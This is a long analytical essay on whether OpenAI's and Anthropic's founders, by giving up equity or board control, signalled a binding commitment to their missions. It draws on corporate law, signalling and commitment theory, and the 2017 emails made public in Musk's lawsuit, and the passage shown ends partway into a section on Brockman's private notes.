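# What it shows that OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders gave up equity and control

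## What the founders gave up, and the legal forms involved

OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers of large AI models, are among the most valuable companies in the world. Their founders accepted limits on their own wealth or power that technology founders seldom accept. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief executive, took no shares in it. OpenAI barred most of its directors from holding a financial stake. Anthropic gave an outside trust the power to elect most of its board. People have read these choices as proof of good faith, as experiments and as good publicity. What the choices show about the founders depends on exactly what each one gave up, and understanding that requires a little company law.

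### Money and votes

Equity is an ownership share in a company. It gives the holder a claim on the company's value, collected through dividends or by selling the share, and a vote, mainly in electing directors. SCORE, an organisation that advises small businesses, names voting rights and dividends as the two main benefits of common stock, the ordinary kind of share. At most companies, each share carries one vote.

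A company can change that ratio by issuing several classes of share with different rights, usually in the founders' favour. According to *Supervoters and Stocks*, an investor guide from FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, founders and managers may hold shares with 10 or even 50 votes each while other shares carry one. The practice has spread since Google went public with two classes in 2004. It lets founders sell much of their stake and still control the company.

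Anthropic has taken the separation much further. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock. Class A is the ordinary share, with one vote and a full claim on the company's value. Class N, which mostly belongs to business partners, has the same claim on value but no vote. Class T belongs to the trust and elects a majority of the directors, but has no economic value. Class F is a single share that the seven co-founders hold jointly. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and has no economic value either. Employees other than the founders receive Class E, which carries a vote on a few limited questions and also has no economic value.

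Votes matter to a founder mostly because they elect the board of directors. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, part of the state law that governs most large American companies, the board manages the company or directs the people who do. In practice, as Anthropic explained when it announced its trust in 2023, the board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires everybody else. The board can also dismiss the chief executive. According to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 142. Officers*, any officer serves only until they resign, are removed or are succeeded. Whoever elects the directors therefore has indirect power over the chief executive. A founder without enough votes to choose a friendly board depends on the board's goodwill, as Altman did in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed him and he returned five days later.

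Shares in a private company are harder to sell because there is no public market for them. Private companies often get round this with a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy shares from employees and other holders. According to *Tender Offer*, a definition on the US securities regulator's website for investors, the buyer sets the price and a time limit, and each holder decides whether to sell. NASPP's *What Is a Tender Offer?* explains that the company can stay private throughout. Employees can become rich this way years before any stock market listing, which gives them a strong interest in who runs the company and what investors think of it.

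### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can earn money and pay salaries, but it cannot distribute its profits. The IRS page *Inurement/private benefit* states that no part of an American charity's net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual, and that the charity may not operate for the benefit of private interests, including its creator's. From the start, a charity's founder gives up the prospect of selling it or taking its surplus, but can keep a seat on its board, and with it a good deal of power. A charity can also own part of a for-profit company whose other investors collect returns, and OpenAI has relied on this arrangement since 2019.

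A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a profit-making company with shareholders. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company, by contrast, may consider other people's interests only where doing so serves the shareholders.

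In July 2026, a Delaware court made clearer how much freedom this gives directors when it ruled on a rescue financing at MPower, a student lender and PBC. Two existing lenders had offered urgent cash in return for the option to take about 85% of the company at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in its last funding round. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. According to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, the court dismissed the case and held that the directors of a PBC, unlike those of an ordinary company, do not have to seek the best available price when control changes hands.

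The same law gives outsiders almost no means of making directors use that freedom for the public. Only shareholders can sue, not the intended beneficiaries, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. OpenAI is unlisted, so its shareholders would need the full 2%, worth about $17 billion at its mid-2026 valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic is now listed, so $2 million is enough. Even a shareholder who qualifies will lose if the directors were informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment might approve their decision. It has also become easier for a company to give up PBC status, because since 2020, as Cooley notes, Delaware has not required a supermajority of shareholders for a company to become a PBC or stop being one.

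Anthropic acknowledged the main weakness of the public benefit corporation in 2023, when it wrote that the form lets directors weigh the public interest but leaves them accountable only to shareholders. It gave this as its reason for adding a trust.

### The two companies

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. OpenAI (2015) announced $1 billion in commitments from donors and promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they created a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, set at 100 times the investment for first-round investors, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). In an October 2025 recapitalisation,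 the company exchanged the capped interests for ordinary shares in a new PBC. When the exchange closed, the nonprofit held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing (Associated Press, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). In an interview, Altman has since ruled out a listing that year (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

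Anthropic's seven co-founders, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, started the company in 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. The company's 2021 investment documents already included a plan for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, which was not due to elect a director until 2023. That year Anthropic replaced the plan with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and issued the Class T shares through which they elect directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted seven board seats in October 2026. The trust had the right to fill four, one of which was vacant. Holders of common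 stock had elected the two Amodeis, and outside investors had chosen the remaining director. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026.

### The three choices

| Who gave something up | What they gave up | When | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | A direct ownership share in OpenAI | From 2019, when OpenAI first had equity to offer | No one in particular; the other holders' portions are larger as a result |
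| OpenAI's directors | Financial stakes, for all but a minority of the board; directors with stakes also lost their vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict | 2019 | The directors without stakes, who alone could vote on such conflicts |
| Anthropic's founders and investors | The power to elect a majority of the board | 2023, taking effect in stages over up to four years | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

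Altman gave up money and stayed in charge. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he confirmed in the autumn of 2026 that his only exposure to OpenAI's value is a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the start-up investor. Anthropic's founders kept their shares and gave up votes. OpenAI's rule on directors is harder to classify as a founder's sacrifice, because much of the burden fell on people who joined the board from outside and had no stake to surrender. The rule was stricter than current Delaware law, under which owning shares does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest when weighing profit against the public benefit.

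### What the choices might mean

The founders may have meant to bind themselves, so that their pledge would hold even when breaking it became profitable. Some of OpenAI's statements and agreements support this reading. In 2019 it wrote that it was committed to its mission "legally and personally", and it had investors and employees sign agreements that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. In September 2026, Altman similarly told Fortune that OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" so that it could make decisions against its shareholders' interests at moments like the present one. Altman is an interested party explaining the structure after the fact, but his account is consistent with what the company wrote in 2019.

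Alternatively, the founders may have been sincere about the purpose while expecting to revise the arrangement. The same paragraph of the 2019 announcement also supports this reading, since OpenAI warned in it that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". Anthropic was more open about this, calling its trust an experiment and saying that few people get such a thing right on the first try. It also included an override clause, which let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

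The least flattering possibility is that the founders adopted these arrangements because they were useful at the time. OpenAI had no products and no revenue in 2015, and its *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* later said that a nonprofit structure "seemed fitting" in those circumstances. Founders sacrifice little by giving up profits when they don't expect any soon. Doing so may also help with hiring. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it hoped its goal and structure would be what mattered most to the best people in the field.

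These readings lead to different expectations. Founders who want to be bound have reason to let somebody who is likely to refuse them decide on any revisions. Founders who expect to revise the arrangement will keep a way of doing so and will probably mention it in advance. If the arrangement was only ever useful, they should drop it when it stops being useful. The last two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a change that founders say the mission needs is often one that the business needs too. OpenAI justified both the 2019 arm and the 2025 recapitalisation by the need to raise capital for its mission, which an opportunist would say as readily as a believer. The size of the sacrifice is evidence of intent only to the extent that someone without that intent would have refused to make it. The founders may also have had different motives. Eleven people launched OpenAI's research team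 and its board of co-chairs, and some may have been sincere about the arrangement while others merely found it convenient.

Whether the founders were sincere is also a separate question from whether the legal arrangements bound them. Anthropic's founders may have wanted the trust to last, but its terms still included the override clause. An arrangement adopted for convenience can also turn out to be binding. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could complete its recapitalisation, and it would have faced those officials whatever its founders had privately intended in 2015. Musk's lawsuit over the conversion to a profit-making business might have shed light on both questions, but the judge dismissed it in May 2026 after the jury found, according to the Associated Press, that he had sued too late.

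A founder's intentions can also change while the arrangement stays in place. Dina reports that Altman now calls his decision to take no equity a mistake and says he wishes he had just taken the stock. His regret in 2026 is poor evidence of what he intended in 2019. He still has no direct stake, but that does not establish that anything prevented him from acquiring one.

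## When a sacrifice is evidence of intent

According to signalling theory, a sacrifice reveals intent only if people without that intent would refuse to make it. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s to explain how people with hidden qualities convince others that they have them. Separate work on commitment asks what makes people keep a promise once they would gain by breaking it. A founder who gives away a fortune can signal sincere intent without being committed to it, because they may still be free to change course the next day.

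### Signals that separate

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. Every applicant can claim to be able, so the employer learns little from the claim. Applicants can also acquire things that an employer can see, such as education. Spence showed that education can sort applicants only if the able ones need less money, time or effort to get it than the others do. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

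His numerical example has two groups of applicants, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less able group y and the able group y/2, and it adds nothing to anyone's output. The employer pays 2 to applicants who have at least a required amount, y*, and 1 to the rest. Less able applicants will skip the education if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if y* is above 1. Able applicants will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if y* is below 2. So if the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the able applicants get the education. At 1.5, a less able applicant would net 0.5 with the education and 1 without it, while an able applicant would net 1.25 with it and 1 without it.

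In the same market, everyone can also end up sending the signal, so that nobody learns anything from it. Suppose the applicants are split evenly between the two groups, and the employer treats a lack of education as proof of low ability but pays every educated applicant the average, 1.5. All the applicants will then meet any education requirement below 0.5, because they would lose more in pay by skipping it than they would spend on meeting it. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist even if it conveys no information. A public-spirited company structure could become a requirement of this kind if recruits and regulators came to expect one from every AI developer.

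He notes that applicants need not think of themselves as signalling when they get an education. A founder's sacrifice can likewise be informative even if the founder never meant to send a message. He also notes that a signal may reveal one trait and not another, because how hard it is to send may depend on the first but not the second. How hard it is to give up money depends most directly on how much a person wants money, which is not the same trait as wanting to be bound.

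### The power to bind oneself

Commitment works by changing the choices a person will face later. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a class of tactics based on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer and holds out for more than $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he will not pay it. A seller who understands the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

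Schelling pointed out a weakness in this device. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The third party has reason to accept, because it collects nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000. Such a contract therefore shifts the negotiation to the third party, and it holds only if that party is hard to reach or has little reason to give way. Betting with many people helps, because buying them all off is expensive. Betting with an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating would also help.

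A founder's pledge is only as firm as the person who can release the founder from it. If the founder appoints that person or can replace them, release may be easy to get.

Promises also need somebody who can enforce them. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Schelling explained that this right is valuable because a company that nobody can sue cannot make a believable promise, so it cannot borrow or sign contracts. Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation, so the public cannot enforce the directors' promise to it, however sincere that promise is.

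Vague terms weaken a commitment too. Schelling cited the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to others. It had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had raised or lowered a country's aid. A pledge to put the mission ahead of profit is hard to check for the same reason. A rule that bars most directors from holding shares is much easier to check, since an outsider can count the directors and ask what they own.

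People who want to escape a commitment often look for a way to reinterpret it so that they haven't broken it. Schelling considered this a normal part of bargaining, because openly backing down would make a negotiator less credible the next time. A company that presents a revised structure as faithful to its original purpose may be doing the same.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a government can make its intentions believable. It can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by ensuring that it will suffer later if it doesn't follow through, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that the distinction cleared up a long confusion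 in her field between signalling and commitment.

For founders, sunk costs and tied hands differ mainly in timing. Money that a founder gave up in 2019 is evidence of what the founder wanted then, but it doesn't restrain the founder in 2026, because the money is gone whether or not the founder keeps the pledge. A founder with tied hands loses no money at the start but would find it difficult or impossible to change course later. Altman's forgone stake is closer to a sunk cost, and Anthropic's transfer of board seats to a trust is closer to tied hands.

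Neither of Fearon's two types of signal fits perfectly. Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that they differ both in when the signaller incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the signaller does next. Varying these separately gives four types.

| | The cost falls whatever the signaller does next | The cost depends on what the signaller does next |
|---|---|---|
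| **Paid at the time** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost, which the signaller recovers by following through |
| **Paid later** | Instalment cost | Tied hands, where the signaller pays only for backing down |

The term "instalment costs" fits a founder without shares particularly well, because the founder forgoes another year's gain each year that the company grows. The founder can stop forgoing these gains by accepting a grant of shares. Quek observed that a signaller may never pay some instalment costs in full, and he proposed adding something that ties the signaller's hands. For example, a founder who wanted people to treat a forgone stake as permanent could sign a contract that barred any later grant and gave an outsider the right to enforce it.

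Experiments give some idea of how observers react to such signals. Quek told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, varying the type of signal and setting its cost at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands made the threat more believable only when the cost was high. Reducible costs helped even when the cost was low. Politicians seem to respond to costly signals as well. In a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*) found that both of Fearon's types of signal affected how members judged a leader's resolve. These experiments measure whether people believe a signal but cannot establish that the belief is correct.

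Clear examples of sacrifices made only to signal intent are scarce outside the laboratory. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the standard cases in the international relations literature and found almost none in which a state had clearly spent money just to make a point. Most real acts also bring other benefits. Mobilising troops costs money but also makes victory more likely, and Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that bluffing can be worthwhile when one act has both effects. An unusual company structure may likewise reduce the founders' control while bringing them staff, donations or goodwill, and the more it brings in, the more attractive it becomes to someone who is bluffing.

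### A founder's choice in numbers

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. A founder makes a sacrifice if

B ≥ q · w · V

B is the gain from being believed, which might include easier hiring, cheaper capital or lighter regulation. V is the value the founder gives up. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the founder cares about money, and q is the founder's estimate of the chance that the sacrifice will be permanent. The right-hand side is therefore the founder's expected loss, if a reversal would restore everything.

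Suppose B is $3 billion and V is $10 billion. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented to illustrate the inequality.

| Founder | w | q | Expected cost ($ billion) | Makes the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, cares little about money | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Opportunist, sacrifice is permanent | 1 | 1 | 10 | No |
| Opportunist, expects to revise it | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | Yes |
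| Rich, cares little about money, has no wish to be bound | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Sincere, cares more about money | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | No |

When the sacrifice is permanent, Spence's condition is met. The sincere founder in the first row accepts and the opportunist refuses, so an observer can tell them apart. If the opportunist sees only a 20% chance (q = 0.2) that the sacrifice will last, the expected cost falls from $10 billion to $2 billion, the same as the sincere founder's. Both then make the sacrifice, so the signal is worthless. With these numbers, the opportunist will copy the act whenever q is 0.3 or less.

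The last row shows a sincere founder who cares somewhat more about money and intends never to reverse the sacrifice. This founder faces a cost of $5 billion and declines, while the opportunist, who expects a revision, accepts. A revisable sacrifice can therefore attract the wrong founders and put off some of the right ones, because people who take their promises seriously count the full cost of keeping them.

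The rich founder in the fourth row has a different motive. Another billion dollars changes little for somebody who already has several, and that person may care far more about influence, or about running the company that builds an important technology. Giving up the money permanently costs this founder $2 billion, the same as the sincere one. The sacrifice rules out greed as the main motive, but it doesn't show whether the founder would accept any limit on power.

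V must also be the value the founder expected at the time. If the stake had seemed likely to be worth only $2 billion, an opportunist would have given it up even permanently, because $2 billion is less than B. OpenAI's 2026 valuation is therefore a poor guide to what anyone there thought they were sacrificing in 2019.

B also changes, because it depends on what observers believe. Investors and recruits have less reason to reward a sacrifice once they realise that opportunists are making it too. A founder gains most when observers think the arrangement is permanent and the founder privately knows it isn't. A founder who publicly warns that the arrangement may change gives up part of that gain. The warning is some evidence that the founder is honest, but also that the founder planned from the start to revise the arrangement.

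Tied hands instead separate founders by what they plan to do, which is what an observer of OpenAI or Anthropic wants to know. Suppose breaking a pledge would cost $5 billion in lawsuits and lost staff. A founder who sees a 10% chance of ever breaking it expects to pay $0.5 billion, while one who sees an 80% chance expects to pay $4 billion. With B still at $3 billion, the first founder signs and the second refuses, even if they care equally about money. But the penalty works only if someone is able and willing to impose it.

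### How far one act should change an observer's mind

Real founders do not divide neatly into those who always make a sacrifice and those who never do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, handles the cases in between. In an illustrative example, an observer begins by giving a founder a 0.5 chance of having binding intent. The observer thinks that a founder with that intent would make the sacrifice with probability 0.8, and one without it with probability 0.4. After seeing the sacrifice, the observer should raise the estimate to

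(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

Now suppose the founder gave up little or could easily reverse the sacrifice, so that a founder without binding intent would have made it with probability 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.53, so the observer has learned almost nothing. The founder did the same thing in both cases, and only the observer's estimate of how readily other people would have done it changed.

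Later conduct can be more informative than the original act. Suppose that breaking the pledge becomes profitable, and that a founder with binding intent would keep it with probability 0.9 and a founder without it with probability 0.3. If the founder keeps the pledge, an observer who had put the probability of binding intent at 0.53 should raise it to about 0.77. This assumes the founder was free to break the pledge. If a court or a regulator would have stopped the founder anyway, founders with and without binding intent would both have kept it, so the observer should stay at 0.53, although the outcome would show that the arrangement was strong.

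### Nonprofit status as a promise

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that nonprofits arise from what he called contract failure, in which some buyers and donors cannot judge what they are getting. A person who pays for famine relief abroad, for instance, will rarely find out how much food arrived. An organisation that cannot distribute its profits has less to gain by cheating such people, so they have more reason to trust it.

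In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001), Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned this into a model in which the founder can be entirely selfish. The founder collects payment first and then chooses the quality of the product, which no court can verify. Shoddy work saves money but hurts the founder's reputation or conscience. The founder of an ordinary company keeps each dollar saved, but the founder of a nonprofit can enjoy it only through perks such as a better office or longer holidays, so it is worth less to them, perhaps 50 cents. The nonprofit founder is therefore less tempted to cut quality, and customers, foreseeing this, pay more at the start. If the higher price outweighs the loss from taking profits as perks, a selfish founder will choose to set up a nonprofit.

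Glaeser and Shleifer's main result does not depend on altruism, so founding a nonprofit does not prove that a founder is altruistic. They did allow that choosing a nonprofit could signal altruism where customers cannot observe a founder's motives directly, since people who care more about quality than money give up less by choosing it.

Glaeser and Shleifer added that the promise is valuable only if the founder cannot collect the money, then convert the nonprofit into an ordinary company and keep the profits. They thought American law made this difficult enough for the promise to be fairly credible, though they acknowledged some abuses. Their condition corresponds to q in the inequality above. The easier the conversion, the less a founder gives up by starting as a nonprofit.

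The model also implies that a very profitable enterprise is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because perks are a poor substitute for large profits. A selfish founder who sensibly chose the nonprofit form when no profits were in sight would regret it once they appeared. By that reasoning, such a founder would move away from a pure nonprofit as AI became lucrative, as OpenAI did, though a sincere founder short of money for computing power might have done the same. Falling revenue can also lead nonprofits to convert. Glaeser and Shleifer noted that many American hospitals gave up nonprofit status when insurers reduced their income, which left less to spend on perks.

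They also observe that nonprofits often fill their boards with donors, or with people who have no interest in the perks, which strengthens the promise. OpenAI's later rule on directors is similar, since a disinterested director serves the same purpose in a company that has shareholders.

The theory fits some nonprofits better than others. Hansmann (1981), replying to a critic, stressed that contract failure is much weaker where a nonprofit sells services than where it depends on donations. OpenAI began by depending on donations but came to earn its money from customers, who need the promise less than the early donors did because they can try a chatbot and switch to another if they dislike it. Early employees may also have needed the promise. *Thanks for nothing?* (2010) notes in its summary of the literature that nonprofit status can also assure people that managers will not use donated labour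 for private gain. A researcher who turned down higher pay elsewhere for the sake of OpenAI's mission was donating labour in this sense.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofits are not in general more trustworthy than for-profits. It says that comparing only what their managers would gain by cheating is a mistake, because even a small gain can be enough to tempt a manager who has little to lose. On this view, the bar on distributing profits is at best one safeguard among several, and an observer would want to know who oversees the managers.

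### When keeping shares is the signal

Investors have traditionally seen it as a good sign when founders keep their shares, not when they give them up. In *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (1977), Hayne Leland and David Pyle considered an entrepreneur who knows more about a project's prospects than investors do. Holding a large stake is risky because it ties up the entrepreneur's wealth in one venture. An entrepreneur who expects the project to succeed minds this risk less than one who has doubts. Keeping a large stake is therefore a credible signal that the project is good, and selling most of it suggests the reverse.

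This makes forgoing equity ambiguous. A chief executive without shares may look trustworthy to someone worried about greed, but an investor may wonder whether the executive expects the shares to be worth much or will work hard enough to make them valuable. Leland and Pyle's argument applies only loosely here, because they were writing about entrepreneurs who sell part of a project to outsiders, and declining shares brings in no cash. Even so, B can be positive with regulators and recruits and negative with investors. A founder who wanted only to please investors would normally keep the stake.

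### The case for promises that can change

A sincere founder has good reasons to want some revisability, though it has looked like a defect so far. Nobody drafting a company's charter can foresee every situation in which it will apply, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI. Suppose a laboratory promises never to take outside investment, to keep its research independent. If the cost of computing then rises a thousandfold, the laboratory can keep its promise only by abandoning the research it was founded to do, which the promise was meant to protect.

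Schelling warned that two parties who bind themselves to incompatible positions can end up in a stalemate neither wants, and that a commitment the other side doesn't understand gives up flexibility needlessly. He noted that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would be better off undoing it. Releasing someone from a commitment can therefore benefit everyone, including the people the promise was meant to protect.

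If founders can change a rule in an emergency, they may also be tempted to change it for their own benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that events will make a rule harmful, doing 10 units of harm to the mission if nobody can change it. The expected harm from a rigid rule is then 2. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the founders will be tempted to drop the rule for their own benefit, which would do 6 units of harm. If they can change the rule as they please, they will fix it when it is harmful but also give in to temptation, so the expected harm is 3 and the rigid rule is better on these numbers.

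A third party with the power to approve changes can do better than either. If that party allows 90% of the justified revisions and blocks 80% of the self-serving ones, the expected loss falls to 0.8. But the third party has to be independent. One that approves 90% of all requests, justified or not, raises the expected loss to 2.9, which is hardly better than letting the founders decide for themselves.

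Founders can therefore intend to bind themselves even if the arrangement can be revised, provided they have given up control over the revisions. The most important facts about an override clause like Anthropic's are who can use it and what they stand to gain.

### Four tests

Four tests follow from all this, and they apply to each of the founders' arrangements in turn.

A founder's net sacrifice is what the founder gave up minus what came back in other ways, such as a high salary, outside investments, continued control or an easier time hiring. Both amounts must reflect what the founder could reasonably have expected when making the choice. The founder's existing wealth also matters, because it affects how much the money was worth to them.

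The second test is permanence, or how likely it seemed at the time that the sacrifice would last. Expiry dates, amendment clauses, public warnings that the structure might change, and the absence of any rule against taking the money later all lower that likelihood.

The third test is who can reverse the arrangement. It offers the least protection if the founder can reverse it alone, and may offer little more if the founder needs only the approval of a board that the founder chose. Shareholders can refuse the founder, but they often gain from loosening a limit on profit, which gives them a reason to agree. An attorney general or a trustee with no financial interest has less reason to agree, but may lack the information or the will to object.

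The last is what happened when keeping the pledge meant giving up a lot. If it never did, the pledge's survival is weak evidence. If it did and the pledge held, it matters whether the founder chose to keep it or somebody else insisted. A revision counts most heavily against an intent to be bound when the founder gained from it and didn't need the consent of anyone likely to object.

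## What OpenAI's founders wrote in private about money and control

A lawsuit Elon Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024 made public emails, messages and private notes from 2015 to 2018. In them, four co-founders argue about shares and control: Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman (now OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (who led its research). These records are more direct evidence of intent than outsiders usually have, since they usually have to infer it from what founders gave up.

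The two sides in the lawsuit chose most of what the public has seen of the founders' private writing. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's notes through discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant documents, and quoted the passages that helped their case. OpenAI replied with longer extracts it selected. The record includes Brockman's private thoughts, but mostly only what Altman and Musk were willing to tell other people.

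### Pay and structure in 2015

On 20 November 2015, a few weeks before OpenAI launched, Altman emailed Musk a plan for a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, after Y Combinator, which Altman then ran. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outside members by majority vote, according to the emails OpenAI (2024) published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

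Musk wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator. He also objected to giving people Y Combinator stock along with a salary from the nonprofit because, he wrote, the combination "muddies the alignment of incentives". His complaint implies that even the nonprofit plan gave some people a chance of investment gains. He thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

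The founders chose the nonprofit anyway. In her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the lawsuit, wrote that under its founding terms OpenAI would not be "organized for the private gain of any person" and its foundation would own the technology. Musk donated about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In an earlier ruling, quoted in Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, the judge wrote that Altman and Brockman had "made foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves.

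The founders therefore considered a for-profit alternative in 2015 and deliberately chose a nonprofit instead. But in their emails of 20 November, neither man promised that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit or estimated what shares in a company might have been worth.

### The 2017 negotiations

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they would need far more computing power than donors would pay for. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. On 12 July Sutskever estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, and he asked for OpenAI's cluster to grow from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. The next day Brockman wrote to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between with Musk, that Musk now doubted whether a nonprofit was still the right structure. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed.

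A week later Brockman sent Musk a timetable. OpenAI, then 19 months old, would remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit developer of AI and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at some later date. In August its software beat top professionals in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step, and six weeks of bargaining followed.

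Musk asked for most of OpenAI's equity and wanted to be chief executive. On 4 September, Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%. By OpenAI's account, Musk said on a call that he did not care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which investors in the first funding round, mostly Musk himself, would appoint four directors. Ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members. At 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum.

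Under Musk's terms, that dilution might never have happened. Adding a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked an addition. Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven, and kept their majority, for as long as he liked. Two days after he sent the proposal, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to carry it out.

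Altman's aims are harder to reconstruct. The 2017 emails that OpenAI published include no figure for the share he wanted. He too wanted to be chief executive, and he had introduced Musk to the idea of a public benefit corporation, which the founders called a "b-corp". Brockman and Sutskever later acknowledged that he had resisted Musk's demand for control more firmly than they had.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent both men an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, but they replied that he might keep control anyway, "despite current intent to the contrary", and that it would be a mistake to build a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. This is the case for limiting a founder's power whatever his intentions, and they made it while bargaining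 over a company in which they expected to hold shares. They also wrote that they would give up equity and personal control, and make themselves "easily firable", if working with Musk required it.

They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning what he was ultimately trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting the chief executive's title had changed during the talks, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

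They then admitted that they had let the idea of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not challenged Musk on control because they thought their own equity was good enough. By their own account, the prospect of shares had nearly led them to accept a degree of control that they considered dangerous. This is some of the most persuasive evidence in the record, because the admission was unflattering and the two men made it to the people best placed to use it against them.

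Musk ended the talks that day. He told them to start something of their own or continue as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure".

OpenAI says the talks failed because it refused to give Musk unilateral control. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* likewise reports that Musk grew frustrated when two co-founders objected to how much power he would hold. The emails support that account. All four men were willing to create a for-profit company, and the nonprofit survived the autumn of 2017 largely because they could not agree on who would control its replacement.

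### Brockman's notes

Brockman recorded his thoughts during and after the talks in files that Musk's side calls a diary. In September he wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

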